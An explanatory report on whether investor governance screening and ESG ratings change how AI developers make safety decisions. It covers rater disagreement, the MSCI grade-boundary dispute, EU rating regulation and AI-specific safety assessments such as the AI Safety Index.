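# Whether investor governance screening changes how AI companies handle safety

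## What investor governance screening is and how it could reach safety decisions

Investor governance screening means assessing how a company is run to decide whether to hold its shares or debt, on what terms, and how to vote. It is part of a wider practice of using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score a company's record or risks in those three areas. Investors have bought these ratings for about two decades. The governance part covers who sits on the board, who can remove directors, how executives earn their pay and whether the accounts are honest. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to sell shares to the public, and investors have started to ask the same questions about them.

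It is uncertain whether investor governance screening makes AI companies more careful. Screening might change what a company does. It might only sort careful companies from careless ones, so that different investors end up owning each. Or it might improve companies' paperwork without changing their conduct.

"Careful" here describes a company's safety practice, which is what it does to prevent its AI models from causing harm through testing, safeguards, release decisions, security, staffing and incident reporting. Suppose, for example, that a developer has finished training a model and set a launch date. Its testers see early signs that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon and ask for six more weeks to investigate. The managers can wait, losing six weeks of sales while rivals release, or launch on time with the safeguards they have. Screening affects safety if something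 investors do, or might do, makes the managers more likely to wait.

### What investors can do, and who does it

The bluntest way to screen a company is to refuse to own it. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviews 64 works on whether investors change companies and distinguishes several rules for refusing. Negative screening drops whole industries, such as tobacco. Norm-based screening drops companies that breach widely accepted standards of conduct. Best-in-class screening keeps the top scorers within each industry. In ESG integration, analysts use ratings in their ordinary valuation work, so a poor score may only shrink the holding.

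A fund that excludes every AI developer gives none of them a reason to wait six weeks before a launch, because waiting would not get the company back into the fund. A best-in-class fund could give them one if waiting raised a company's score.

Investors who keep their shares can also question managers in private, which is called engagement, and vote on directors and shareholder proposals. In the United States, these proposals usually do not bind the company. Investors who supply new money can attach conditions to it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in the AI developer Anthropic as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. A funder could in principle tie money to completed safety tests in the same way.

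Each kind of actor has something different to withhold:

- Rating firms can withhold a good grade and nothing else. One of them had more than 16,000 companies on its books by mid-2024, according to Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2025), a guide for the companies it rates.
- Index providers such as MSCI draw up the lists of companies that passive funds copy, so they can withhold automatic buyers. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Funds tracking $5.79 trillion in MSCI assets then had ten trading days to buy its shares, by the account in Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026).
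- Asset managers invest other people's savings and can withhold purchases and votes.
- Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds own or look after the savings themselves. They can also withhold business from an asset manager whose approach they dislike.
- Proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, tell shareholders how to vote and can withhold a recommendation. Both oppose share structures that give founders extra votes, a stance that Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, attacks as dogma.
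- Venture investors fund private companies in rounds and can withhold the next one.

### Four links from a rating to a launch date

For any of these actors to move the launch date, four things have to hold at once:

1. Measurement: the assessment tracks safety practice.
2. Action: investors act on the assessment.
3. Cost: their action costs the company something that its managers notice.
4. Response: the managers' cheapest way to satisfy investors is a real change in conduct.

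A governance score can fail to capture safety decisions even when the analyst asks sensible questions. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that investors use, scored Anthropic before the company went public. It gave "governance optionality" 8.0 and expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the company had published its prospectus. The open questions were whether the company's conversion was complete, whether a dual-class share structure would give two of its founders control, and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, would keep its status. Shareholders have good reason to care about these questions, but a six-week delay to the launch would not have settled any of them. Control may still affect the launch indirectly, since a board that shareholders cannot remove is free to delay it or go ahead.

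Some investors find it harder than others to act on a poor score. An index fund cannot sell a company's shares because of the score while the company remains in the index, so it can only talk to the company and vote. Other investors may buy and read a rating without changing what they do.

Selling a developer's shares usually does not directly raise its costs, because most share trades take place between investors and no money leaves the company. Anthropic's share price swung in its first days on the market, but Zinner points out that those trades did not change how much the company had raised. A fund that sells in protest therefore hurts the developer only if enough others sell to push the price down and the managers care about the price, perhaps because they are paid in shares or plan to sell more.

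A company that cares about its governance score could delay a launch or publish a policy that promises to consider delays. Writing the policy takes a lawyer a few weeks, so if both raise the score equally, the company will choose the policy. Sustainalytics assesses management on policy commitments, programs to carry them out, data about results and how the company handles controversies, so a policy document alone should earn some of the available credit, but not all of it.

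Screening can easily fail to change safety decisions, because all four links have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about a quarter of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). The links are probably not independent, since investors may be more willing to act on a measure they trust. Even so, good evidence for one link is only weak evidence that screening changes safety decisions, and most research on the subject has studied one link at a time.

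### Financial materiality

Measurement has a further weakness that lies in the purpose of the ratings. Under the standard of financial materiality, an issue counts only if it could affect the company's own finances, whatever harm it does to others. Sustainalytics applies a test of this kind: an issue is material when it would probably move the enterprise value of an ordinary company in that line of business by a significant amount. (Enterprise value is roughly what a company's shares and debts are worth together, less its cash.)

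The firm's score measures how much of that risk to a company's value remains unmanaged, so a lower score is better. Suppose a company has a single material issue with an exposure of 40 points, and the raters consider three quarters of that risk, or 30 points, manageable. If the company's policies and programs earn a management score of 80 out of 100, it has dealt with 24 of those 30 points. The remaining 6, plus the 10 unmanageable points, give it a score of 16, inside the "low risk" band of 10 to 20.

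A rating based on financial materiality can leave out most of the harm to outsiders. Suppose, using invented figures, that launching without the extra six weeks of tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million. Courts and regulators would make the developer pay a twentieth of the damage, or $5 million in expectation, while the delay would cost it $50 million in lost sales. Waiting would be better for society but worse for the company, so an investor who looks only at the company's value should prefer the launch. The rating would count the $5 million and ignore the other $95 million.

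An investor who owns a slice of the whole market has reason to care about the damage a company does to other businesses, because that damage lowers the value of the rest of the portfolio. This investor needs another measure, since a score for one company's enterprise value doesn't capture that damage.

Some companies adopt a legal form that leaves them room to choose the six-week delay for the public's benefit, despite its cost. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test of such a pledge comes when the public benefit is costly.

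Which issues count as material can also change. Kölbel and colleagues give the example of water-saving equipment, which is not worth buying while water is cheap but becomes material once regulators raise the water tariff. Similarly, a liability law that made the developer pay for all the damage would turn the delay from a $45 million loss into a $50 million gain, at least for a company rich enough to pay. Sustainalytics also adds an issue to a company's rating after a sufficiently serious event, even if it had not considered the issue material for the industry. Managers who foresee a worse rating may act to avoid it, but the rating changes only after the event.

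### How well the evidence supported each route in 2020

The review by Kölbel and colleagues remains a useful starting point because it insists on a strict definition. Investors have an impact only if they change what a company does to the world, compared with what would have happened without them. The company's own impact is a product:

company impact = q × A

Here A is the amount of the company's activity and q is the social or environmental quality of each unit. A company that sells 10,000 solar panels a year, each saving three tons of carbon over its life, has an impact of 30,000 tons. Investors can add 3,000 tons either by financing 10% more panels, which raises A, or by persuading the company to recycle old panels, which raises q by saving 10% more carbon per panel.

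For an AI developer, A might be how much people use its models and q how safe each use is. The growth channel raises A for well-rated companies, which can expand because their capital is cheaper, and lowers it for the rest. The reform channel raises q when a company changes its conduct to win investors back. The growth channel could do real good if a cautious developer took customers from a reckless one, but it would not make either of them postpone a launch.

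The review sorts the ways investors exert influence into engagement, capital allocation and indirect effects. It found the best evidence for engagement. Five studies counted how often companies did what investors asked, and success rates ranged from 18% of 2,152 requests made between 1999 and 2009 to 60% of 847 requests made between 2005 and 2014. Two of the studies also found that the companies' ESG ratings rose afterwards. Requests about governance succeeded most often and environmental requests least often. Requests that called for a costly reorganization succeeded less often than inexpensive ones. Companies that already had good ratings, or had agreed to earlier requests, were more likely to agree.

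Kölbel and colleagues call this strong evidence that engagement works. It is strong for modest requests, but a success rate counts a new policy document the same as a closed factory. They acknowledge this limitation when they call for a measure of how substantial each request is. Some of the companies that agreed may also have been about to make the change anyway. A request to delay a finished product for six weeks looks much more like a costly reorganization than a governance reform.

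Capital allocation, which means buying some companies and avoiding others, had only partial support. Studies showed that investors' preferences can move prices but disagreed about how much, and none had traced a price change through to a change in company practice. Theory suggests that a large share of investors must take part. In one model that the review describes, at least 20% of investors must apply a common screen before a company gains by making a reform that costs 5% of its annual cash flow. Another model puts the threshold at 8% of investors for the technologies needed to limit climate change. The reviewers warn that both figures depend heavily on simplified assumptions. Both also depend on investors applying the same screen, which is unlikely while raters disagree about which companies deserve a good score.

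More expensive capital slows a company's growth only if the company needs outside money. Small, young firms typically do, whereas share prices seem to have little effect on how much large, established firms invest. The newer AI developers fit neither description. Anthropic is young but very large, and according to Zinner it went to market with about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due within twelve months. Investors' terms may well matter more to such a company than to one that can pay for its data centers out of profits.

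Indirect effects had the weakest support. The reviewers found no evidence on whether exclusion stigmatizes a company or whether other investors follow pioneering ones. They found fragmentary evidence on endorsement, where inclusion in a fund or index improves a company's reputation, and on benchmarking, where a low place in a published ranking embarrasses a company. One study found that companies improved their environmental performance after a low ranking, especially when the improvement was cheap and the industry heavily regulated. The reviewers add that missing evidence does not make these effects unimportant. They suggest, for example, that exclusion might discourage people from working for a company. That could matter to AI developers, which compete hard for a small pool of researchers.

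### Who owns the leading developers

Which of these routes investors can use depends on who owns the developer. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have long been publicly listed, so ratings, indexes and shareholder votes all apply to them. SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, which lets Elon Musk control the outcome of shareholder votes. Anthropic created five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

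OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June (AP, 2026), but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's entire board (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*).

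| Developer | Status, December 2026 | Main owners | Who holds the deciding votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed | Public shareholders and founders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through extra-vote shares | Tian |
| Meta | Listed | Public shareholders and founder | Mark Zuckerberg, through extra-vote shares | Lichtenberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk and public shareholders | Musk, with nearly 85% | Tian |
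| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), founders, other investors | Founders, with 50.1% of the general vote; the trust elects four of seven directors | Zinner |
| OpenAI | Private | Microsoft (about 27%), OpenAI Foundation (26%), employees and other investors (47%), all as of October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the whole board | OpenAI |

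## Why ESG raters disagree about the same company

Many outside investors will judge an AI developer partly by scores they buy from a rating firm, and the score depends heavily on which firm they choose. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six firms gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The firms were Sustainalytics, MSCI, S&P Global, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv and KLD, an older American rater that now belongs to MSCI. The correlations between pairs of firms' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

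Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99, but comparing ESG ratings with them is a little unfair. Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow established standards. ESG raters each have to decide what good performance means, and no event like a default shows whether a rating was right.

Governance, the category most relevant here, had the lowest average correlation between raters, at 0.30, which means one rater's governance scores account for only about 9% of the variation in another's. Raters disagreed even about matters of public record, such as whether the chief executive also chairs the board, where the correlation was 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could fall below the average on another rater's list, so a best-in-class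 fund could buy or reject it depending on which rater it used.

### Splitting a disagreement into its parts

Berg and colleagues tried to explain these gaps, which is difficult because the raters break companies down so differently. One used 38 indicators and another used 282. The researchers sorted all 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water, remuneration and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each rater gave each category. The resulting formulas accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the published ratings.

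Two ratings can then differ in three ways:

- Scope: one rater covers a category that the other leaves out.
- Measurement: both cover the category but score the company differently on it.
- Weight: they give the category different importance in the total.

Write C for a rater's category score and w for its weight. The gap between raters a and b is the sum of three terms:

scope = Σ (C_a × w_a) over categories only a covers − Σ (C_b × w_b) over categories only b covers

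measurement = Σ (C_a − C_b) × w* over shared categories

weight = Σ C_a × (w_a − w*) − Σ C_b × (w_b − w*) over shared categories

Here w* is a common set of weights, which the researchers estimated from both raters' scores together. Applying the same weights to both raters' scores isolates the differences in measurement.

Suppose two raters score an AI developer from 0 to 10, and Rater B does not look at safety testing at all.

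| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board independence | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Incidents | 6 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Safety testing | 7 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
| Total | 7.2 | | 3.8 | |

The gap is 3.4 points. To keep the arithmetic short, let A's weights serve as the common weights, which simplifies the paper's method:

scope = 7 × 0.2 = 1.4

measurement = (8 − 3) × 0.5 + (6 − 5) × 0.3 = 2.8

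weight = −[3 × (0.6 − 0.5) + 5 × (0.4 − 0.3)] = −0.8

The weight term is negative because B leaves out safety testing and so puts more weight on the other two categories, which raises its total and narrows the gap. Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether the board is independent, though an investor who noticed only that B ignores safety testing might blame that omission for the low score.

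To find which source matters most, the researchers looked at how the gaps between raters vary across all 924 companies. The variance of the total gap equals the sum of its covariances with the three terms, so each term's share is its covariance with the gap divided by that variance. Averaged over all fifteen pairs of raters, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%.

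MSCI skews these averages because it scores how exposed each company is to an issue as well as how well the company manages it. No other rater had an explicit equivalent, so the method counts the exposure scores as a difference in scope. In the ten pairs that do not involve MSCI, measurement averages about 67%, scope 23% and weight 10%. Under an alternative method in the paper, scope is as important as measurement. The small role of weights is the most robust result, so getting raters to agree on priorities would do little to reduce their disagreement.

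Differences in measurement contributed most to disagreement between ratings in five categories, including product safety and corporate governance. Of the older categories, these two are about the closest to what an investor would want to know about an AI developer. The data are from 2014, with a check using 2017 data, long before investors were concerned about safety tests of language models. Raters who now add a category for these tests have no settled way to measure it, so they will probably disagree about it at least as much.

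Raters also compare the same company with different peers. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) traces 30% of the industry-level differences in ESG scores to the choice of comparison group. The differences were especially large for private companies and those with complex ownership, which disclose less, so raters rely on industry benchmarks. This matters for AI companies because OpenAI is private, Anthropic's ownership is complex, and SpaceX could reasonably be compared with either rocket makers or software companies.

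### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that some of the measurement errors in ESG ratings follow a pattern, which they call the rater effect. A rater who scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others too. An investor therefore can't rely on buying several ratings and averaging them to remove these errors, as would be possible if the errors were random.

Knowing which company a score belonged to explained 22% of the variation in category scores. Letting each company have its own typical score in each category raised that to 47%. Also accounting for which rater assessed which company raised it to 62%. The last 15 percentage points reflect a rater's general view of a company, beyond how that company usually scores in the category.

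"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" finds that a company that gets a high score from a rater in one category tends to get high scores from that rater in others, but it does not establish why. Raters may assign each analyst a set of companies instead of a set of topics, so that the analyst's overall impression of a company affects all its scores. Some raters also refuse a good score to any company that leaves the relevant question blank on a questionnaire, whatever the company actually does. A company that answers few questions then scores poorly in many categories.

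The two explanations have different consequences for AI developers. If the disagreement comes from raters' impressions, a developer with a reputation for caution may get good ratings for testing that nobody has checked. The questionnaire explanation would mean that ratings partly measure how much staff time a company spends on its answers. Averaging several ratings wouldn't reliably fix either problem, because raters may share an impression and a company that skips one questionnaire may well skip others.

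### The dispute over MSCI's grade boundaries

Raters' incentives depend partly on who pays them. Companies pay for their own credit ratings, while investors pay for most ESG ratings. In *Who should pay for ESG ratings?*, Lovo and Olivier (2026) try to explain this difference with a formal model. Charging investors removes an obvious reason to flatter companies, but it may discourage raters from changing grades, because funds that have to follow the grades must trade when they change, and trading costs money.

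Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia, Cristian Foroni and Francesco Tripoli argue in a working paper, *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*, that MSCI has been holding grades steady. MSCI scores each company from 0 to 10 and converts the score into one of seven letter grades, from CCC to AAA. A committee reviews some proposed changes, including moves of two or more grades and moves to the top or bottom grade. The researchers used MSCI's published rules to reconstruct what scores would have been without the committee for about 16,000 companies a year from 2014 to 2022, according to MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026).

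The published scores clustered just short of the boundaries where the grade would have changed, but the reconstructed scores did not. Adjustments also tended to be larger when MSCI's new rating would have departed from a competitor's. MSCI and the competitor might have been reacting to the same news, so the researchers used data from another rater that had changed its method in 2020 and rewritten all its past scores. MSCI's adjustments matched the scores that existed when its committees met, not the rewritten ones.

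MSCI (2026) rejected the paper in a blog post. It makes several points, and they are of uneven quality:

- The researchers could not fully replicate its scoring and overlooked a change of method in 2020. This is the most serious objection. Errors in the reconstruction would blur any pile-up that was already present before the committee met, and the committee would then get the blame for a pattern that came from the model.
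- Its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores. If so, the link with the other rater needs a different explanation, perhaps news or opinions that were circulating at the time. The researchers' test makes this less likely without excluding it.
- Its ratings correlate less with other raters' than almost anyone's. That is true, but a rater can be an outlier in general and still nudge scores near a boundary.
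- In April 2026 its scores for 9,052 issuers showed no systematic pile-up at the boundaries. This says little about 2014 to 2022, and the same passage says that MSCI found and corrected historical patterns where they occurred.

Both sides also cite similar figures for how often grades change, but they interpret them differently. The researchers counted a change in 24.3% of 129,702 yearly observations, which MIT Sloan calls strikingly rare. MSCI puts the rate at 25% or more a year and calls it too high for systematic suppression. Neither interpretation is very informative without an estimate of how often grades should change.

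The claim that investors lose money is also uncertain, because it depends on why share prices fall after a downgrade. Prices fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after downgrades that went through, and the researchers infer that when a downgrade is suppressed, investors hold shares worth less than they think. That follows if the downgrade contains new information about the business. But if prices fall because funds with ESG rules have to sell, suppressing the downgrade also prevents the selling and hides nothing about the company's prospects.

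MSCI could test whether its committee or its model caused the pattern with data it already has. It says it discloses committee adjustments and offers clients the unadjusted scores. If the published scores for 2014 to 2022 pile up at the grade boundaries but the unadjusted ones don't, the committee caused the pattern, whereas if both pile up, the model did. Establishing the committee's motive would need a further test, such as whether it blocked more changes at companies where a new grade would have forced funds to trade more.

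Other raters that sell indexes may also have conflicts of interest. In *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers*, Agrawal, Liu and colleagues examined whether raters tilt scores in ways that help their indexes perform, and found that those with strong index-licensing incentives gave some companies significantly higher ratings. Grades can also be out of date. According to *Can US equity funds time ESG* (2026), MSCI updates the components of its scores continuously but releases final scores once a year. A developer that cut its safety team just after its annual review could therefore keep its old grade for months, even if no one had intervened.

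### When disagreement is a good sign

In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro argue that disagreement among raters can be a sign of a healthy market, because raters who study different things will naturally reach different verdicts.

In their model, an investor considers a project that yields a financial gain Δ and has ESG performance u. The investor values it at

value = Δ + β × u

where β is how much the investor cares about ESG performance. That performance depends on two unrelated categories, each of which is either good or bad. Two raters sell information to the investor. Each can specialize in one category and learn its state perfectly, or cover both and spot a good state only half the time. Neither ever gives a high rating to a bad state.

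Their numerical example shows how the market can go wrong. Each category has a 50% chance of being good, Δ is 120, and u is 100 if both categories are good and −200 otherwise.

The first case is β = 1. The project is worth 220 if both categories are good and −80 if not. An investor who hears from one specialist that its category is good expects (220 − 80) ÷ 2 = 70 and goes ahead. Good news comes half the time, so one specialist's rating is worth 35. Ratings from two specialists reveal whether both categories are good and are worth 220 ÷ 4 = 55. The second specialist therefore adds 20, and each can charge 20. A rater who switched to covering both categories would add nothing to what the other specialist provides, so both stay specialized.

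When the investor cares more (β = 3), the project is worth 420 if both categories are good and −480 if not. Good news about only one category leaves an expected value of −30, so the investor stays out, and a single specialist's rating is worth nothing by itself. Two specialists together would be worth 420 ÷ 4 = 105, but the rater that sets its fee first can take all of it. The second rater does better by covering both categories badly. It recognizes one in four of the projects that are good in both, and its rating is worth 26.25 even to an investor who buys no other. The first rater responds by covering both categories too. Together they recognize nine in sixteen of the projects that are good in both, and their information is worth about 59 instead of 105.

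Investors who care more about ESG therefore end up less informed. For an AI developer, the two categories might be control of the board and safety testing. Investors who insist on good marks for both could get two raters that know a little about each subject, and none that understands well how to test a model. Azarmsa and Shapiro show that greenwashing also discourages specialization, because investors who suspect companies of faking good results demand high marks in every category, which makes a specialist's rating less useful on its own.

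In Azarmsa and Shapiro's model, ratings disagree most when raters specialize in different categories, which is also when investors learn the most. They therefore suggest that the 38% of divergence due to scope could be beneficial. That figure probably overstates the beneficial share, because much of it comes from MSCI's exposure scores, which are used to tailor weights to each company and don't reflect expertise in a neglected subject. The model also assumes that raters report their findings truthfully and that investors read ratings category by category. A fund that follows one rater's combined grade gets little benefit from other raters' specialization.

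### Whether disagreement blunts companies' incentives

Berg and colleagues expect companies to invest less in improvement when raters send mixed signals about what counts. To see why in the invented case, suppose the developer postpones a launch by six weeks for more tests, raising its testing score from 7 to 9. Rater A's total rises by 0.4 points, while Rater B's stays the same. If each rater guides half of ratings-based investment, the developer gets half the reward it would get if Rater A guided all of it.

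*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* finds that, of five major ratings, only MSCI's explains what American funds with an ESG mandate hold. A company that wants those funds as shareholders can therefore concentrate on its MSCI rating and ignore most of the disagreement among raters. The funds' reliance on one rating also makes it easier for investors to apply a common screen, which the models in the 2020 review by Kölbel and colleagues require.

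Concentration makes the incentive clearer but doesn't improve it. If the leading rater leaves out safety testing, as Rater B does, the developer gets no credit for the six-week delay from investors who follow that rater. Even if MSCI scored the developer as Rater A does, the extra 0.4 points might not change its grade. MSCI divides a ten-point scale into seven grades, each about 1.4 points wide, so a gain of that size would move a randomly placed company up a grade a little more than a quarter of the time. If the committee does hold companies back at the boundary, the chance is lower.

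Disagreement among raters may make it harder for companies to improve their ratings with cosmetic changes. When raters look at different evidence, a real improvement should raise most of their scores, while a policy written for one rater's checklist will raise only that rater's score. This protection largely disappears if one rater dominates and only its checklist matters.

Some investors are increasingly looking past headline scores to the data behind them, according to Sustainability Online's *Investors increasingly look beyond ESG ratings scores, says ERM* (2026). BusinessGreen's *Study points to 'sharp drop' in investor confidence in ESG data quality* (2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy ERM, in which investors had lost confidence in the data but still treated ratings as key to their decisions. An investor who examines the underlying data can choose which categories to include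 and how to weight them. This settles the disputes over scope and weight, but not the dispute over measurement, which is the largest of the three.

### What transparency rules can fix

In 2024 the European Union adopted Regulation 2024/3005, which applies from July 2026 and requires firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU to obtain authorization from the European Securities and Markets Authority. They must explain their methods, manage conflicts of interest and state whether a rating concerns risks to the company, its effects on the world, or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must disclose the weights. The regulation does not let the authorities dictate a rater's methods or conclusions. Britain is further behind, and *Why regulating ESG ratings was overdue* (Cash, 2026) argues that a roadmap was overdue.

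Rules like these can show investors how ratings differ in scope and weight. An investor could see that Rater B never looks at safety testing and buy a different rating. The rule on stating a rating's purpose should also help investors notice when a score covers only financially material risks. If the rules also required raters to publish scores from before and after committee review, disputes like the one over MSCI would be much easier to resolve.

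Few of the researchers want regulators to make the ratings themselves agree. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of an ESG score, yet they oppose a standard rating because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier to manipulate. They would instead standardize what companies disclose and give raters a common list of categories. Azarmsa and Shapiro also favor better company disclosure and clear methods, but warn that pushing raters toward common scopes, methods or data could discourage useful specialization. They think two raters who measure the same thing differently may each add information, while Berg and his coauthors see disagreement about checkable facts as a problem to fix.

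Most ratings are close to a weighted sum, a weakness that disclosing the weights doesn't fix. *The Signal in the Noise* points out that a company can then make up for worse conduct in one area with better conduct in another. With Rater A's weights, one extra point for board independence cancels out a loss of two and a half points for safety testing. If the weights are published, investors can see that this exchange is possible, and the company can see how much it must improve in one area to offset worse conduct in another.

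Raters also cannot report what companies keep to themselves. MSCI says its ratings rely solely on public information. If a developer postponed a launch for six weeks to run safety tests and disclosed neither the delay nor the tests, its MSCI rating could not reflect them. Requiring developers to publish what they tested, when, and with what result, in a common format, would probably make their ratings more accurate than any further rule for raters would.

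## How AI companies are rated on governance and safety

At least six schemes now assess how AI companies handle governance or safety, and they differ most in what they are designed to measure. Some measure how much a company's problems could cost its shareholders, and others measure how much harm the company could do to everyone else. In 2026 Anthropic ranked first in one assessment and was labeled "high risk" in another, and both results are defensible.

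### What an ESG rating measures at a software company

Sustainalytics analysts first consider 22 issues and score each subindustry's exposure to them from 2 (low) to 10 (high). They then multiply the score by a company-specific factor called beta, which is 1 for an average company in the subindustry. In the firm's example, a subindustry score of 6 and a beta of 1.35 give a company 8.1 points of exposure. Analysts assess how well the company manages the issue only after calculating its exposure.

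Analysts assess an AI developer's model testing mainly under product governance, an issue that also covers quality and safety at companies with very different products. They score management using indicators that run from 0 to 100. In their published example, a company scores 100 for a very strong environmental policy, 50 for an adequate one and 0 for none.

Going public also changes a company's score. Sustainalytics gives a listed company 7 points of exposure for corporate governance and 2 for stakeholder governance, before any company-specific adjustment. A private company gets 5 points for stakeholder governance and none for corporate governance, because shareholder rights matter less for private companies. A developer that lists its shares therefore adds 4 points of exposure, even if its safety testing stays the same.

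Many funds also use controversy ratings, a separate product that grades incidents from Category 1 to Category 5 (severe). Sustainalytics' *Expanding ESG Transparency in Private Markets* (2026) extended these ratings to an index of large private companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceX. OpenAI and SpaceX each had dozens of incidents, yet as of May 2026 no event at any company in the index rated above Category 2. Most of the incidents concerned product quality and safety, data privacy or intellectual property. OpenAI accounted for more than 70% of the intellectual property controversies, mostly lawsuits by authors and journalists.

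The low ratings partly reflect the companies' high valuations. To judge the financial risk of an incident at a private company, the analysts compare the incident's likely cost with the company's market value. An accident that cost Anthropic $500 million would equal about 0.1% of its April 2026 valuation of about $465 billion. The same loss would equal about a third of the value of Talkdesk, a $1.5 billion call-center software company in the same index, although the victims would lose the same amount in both cases. Sustainalytics rates an event's impact on the outside world separately from its risk to the company, and the two ratings can differ. Meta's quality and safety events, for example, were at Category 4 for impact and Category 3 for risk.

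### Assessments written for investors in AI

Rating firms and researchers have begun writing AI-specific assessments. Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI on six dimensions: political and societal stewardship, integrity, risk and safety, accountability, transparency, and environmental stewardship. It draws on two events from that year. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5 within days of launch, and OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

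These are much closer to frontier safety (the safety of the most capable models) than a generic software rating is. But the analysts study the Fable 5 withdrawal partly because of the swing in valuation that followed, and they offer investors signals for spotting governance problems before those problems affect revenue or profit margins. The report is still about risk to shareholders, and it treats safety as one source of that risk.

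In *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026), Ben Caldecott and Jakob Thomä assess Anthropic's effect on society. They define 45 "Silicon Boundaries", thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Anthropic's business directly touches 20 of them. They judge that its record may ease pressure on four, may add pressure on eight, and is mixed on the remaining eight. Its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons help, for example, while buying hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity ahead of revenue hurts, because the company then has a reason to fill that capacity.

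An investor who owns shares across the whole market could use this kind of analysis because it includes damage to other companies. It is harder to use as a screen because it counts boundaries without combining them into one score, and most of the 45 boundaries concern subjects other than safety testing, such as elections, jobs and energy.

Two further schemes mainly concern companies that use AI. In 2024 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity published a framework based on talks with 28 companies. It helps investors work out where AI matters in a business, then gives them questions about how the company governs it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative surveys companies in many industries about how they govern AI. Both schemes suit a bank that uses a chatbot to screen loan applicants, but they are poorly suited to a developer deciding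 whether its new model could help someone make a weapon. An investor using the CSIRO questions could still add one about delayed launches.

### The AI Safety Index

The most direct assessment of frontier safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes from a nonprofit rather than an investor rater. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on six domains, using 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0).

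| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
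| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Fourteen of the 37 indicators fall in the three domains closest to frontier safety practice. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and who else gets to run them. Safety frameworks covers a company's published rules for acting on the results. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each domain counts equally in the overall grade, so these three make up half of it.

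Within each domain, reviewers decide which indicators matter most. This lets an expert on dangerous-capability tests ignore a trivial indicator, but nobody can recompute a grade from the evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or one gave a B and another a D. Professional ESG raters disagree so much about measurement that it would be useful to know how far these reviewers disagree.

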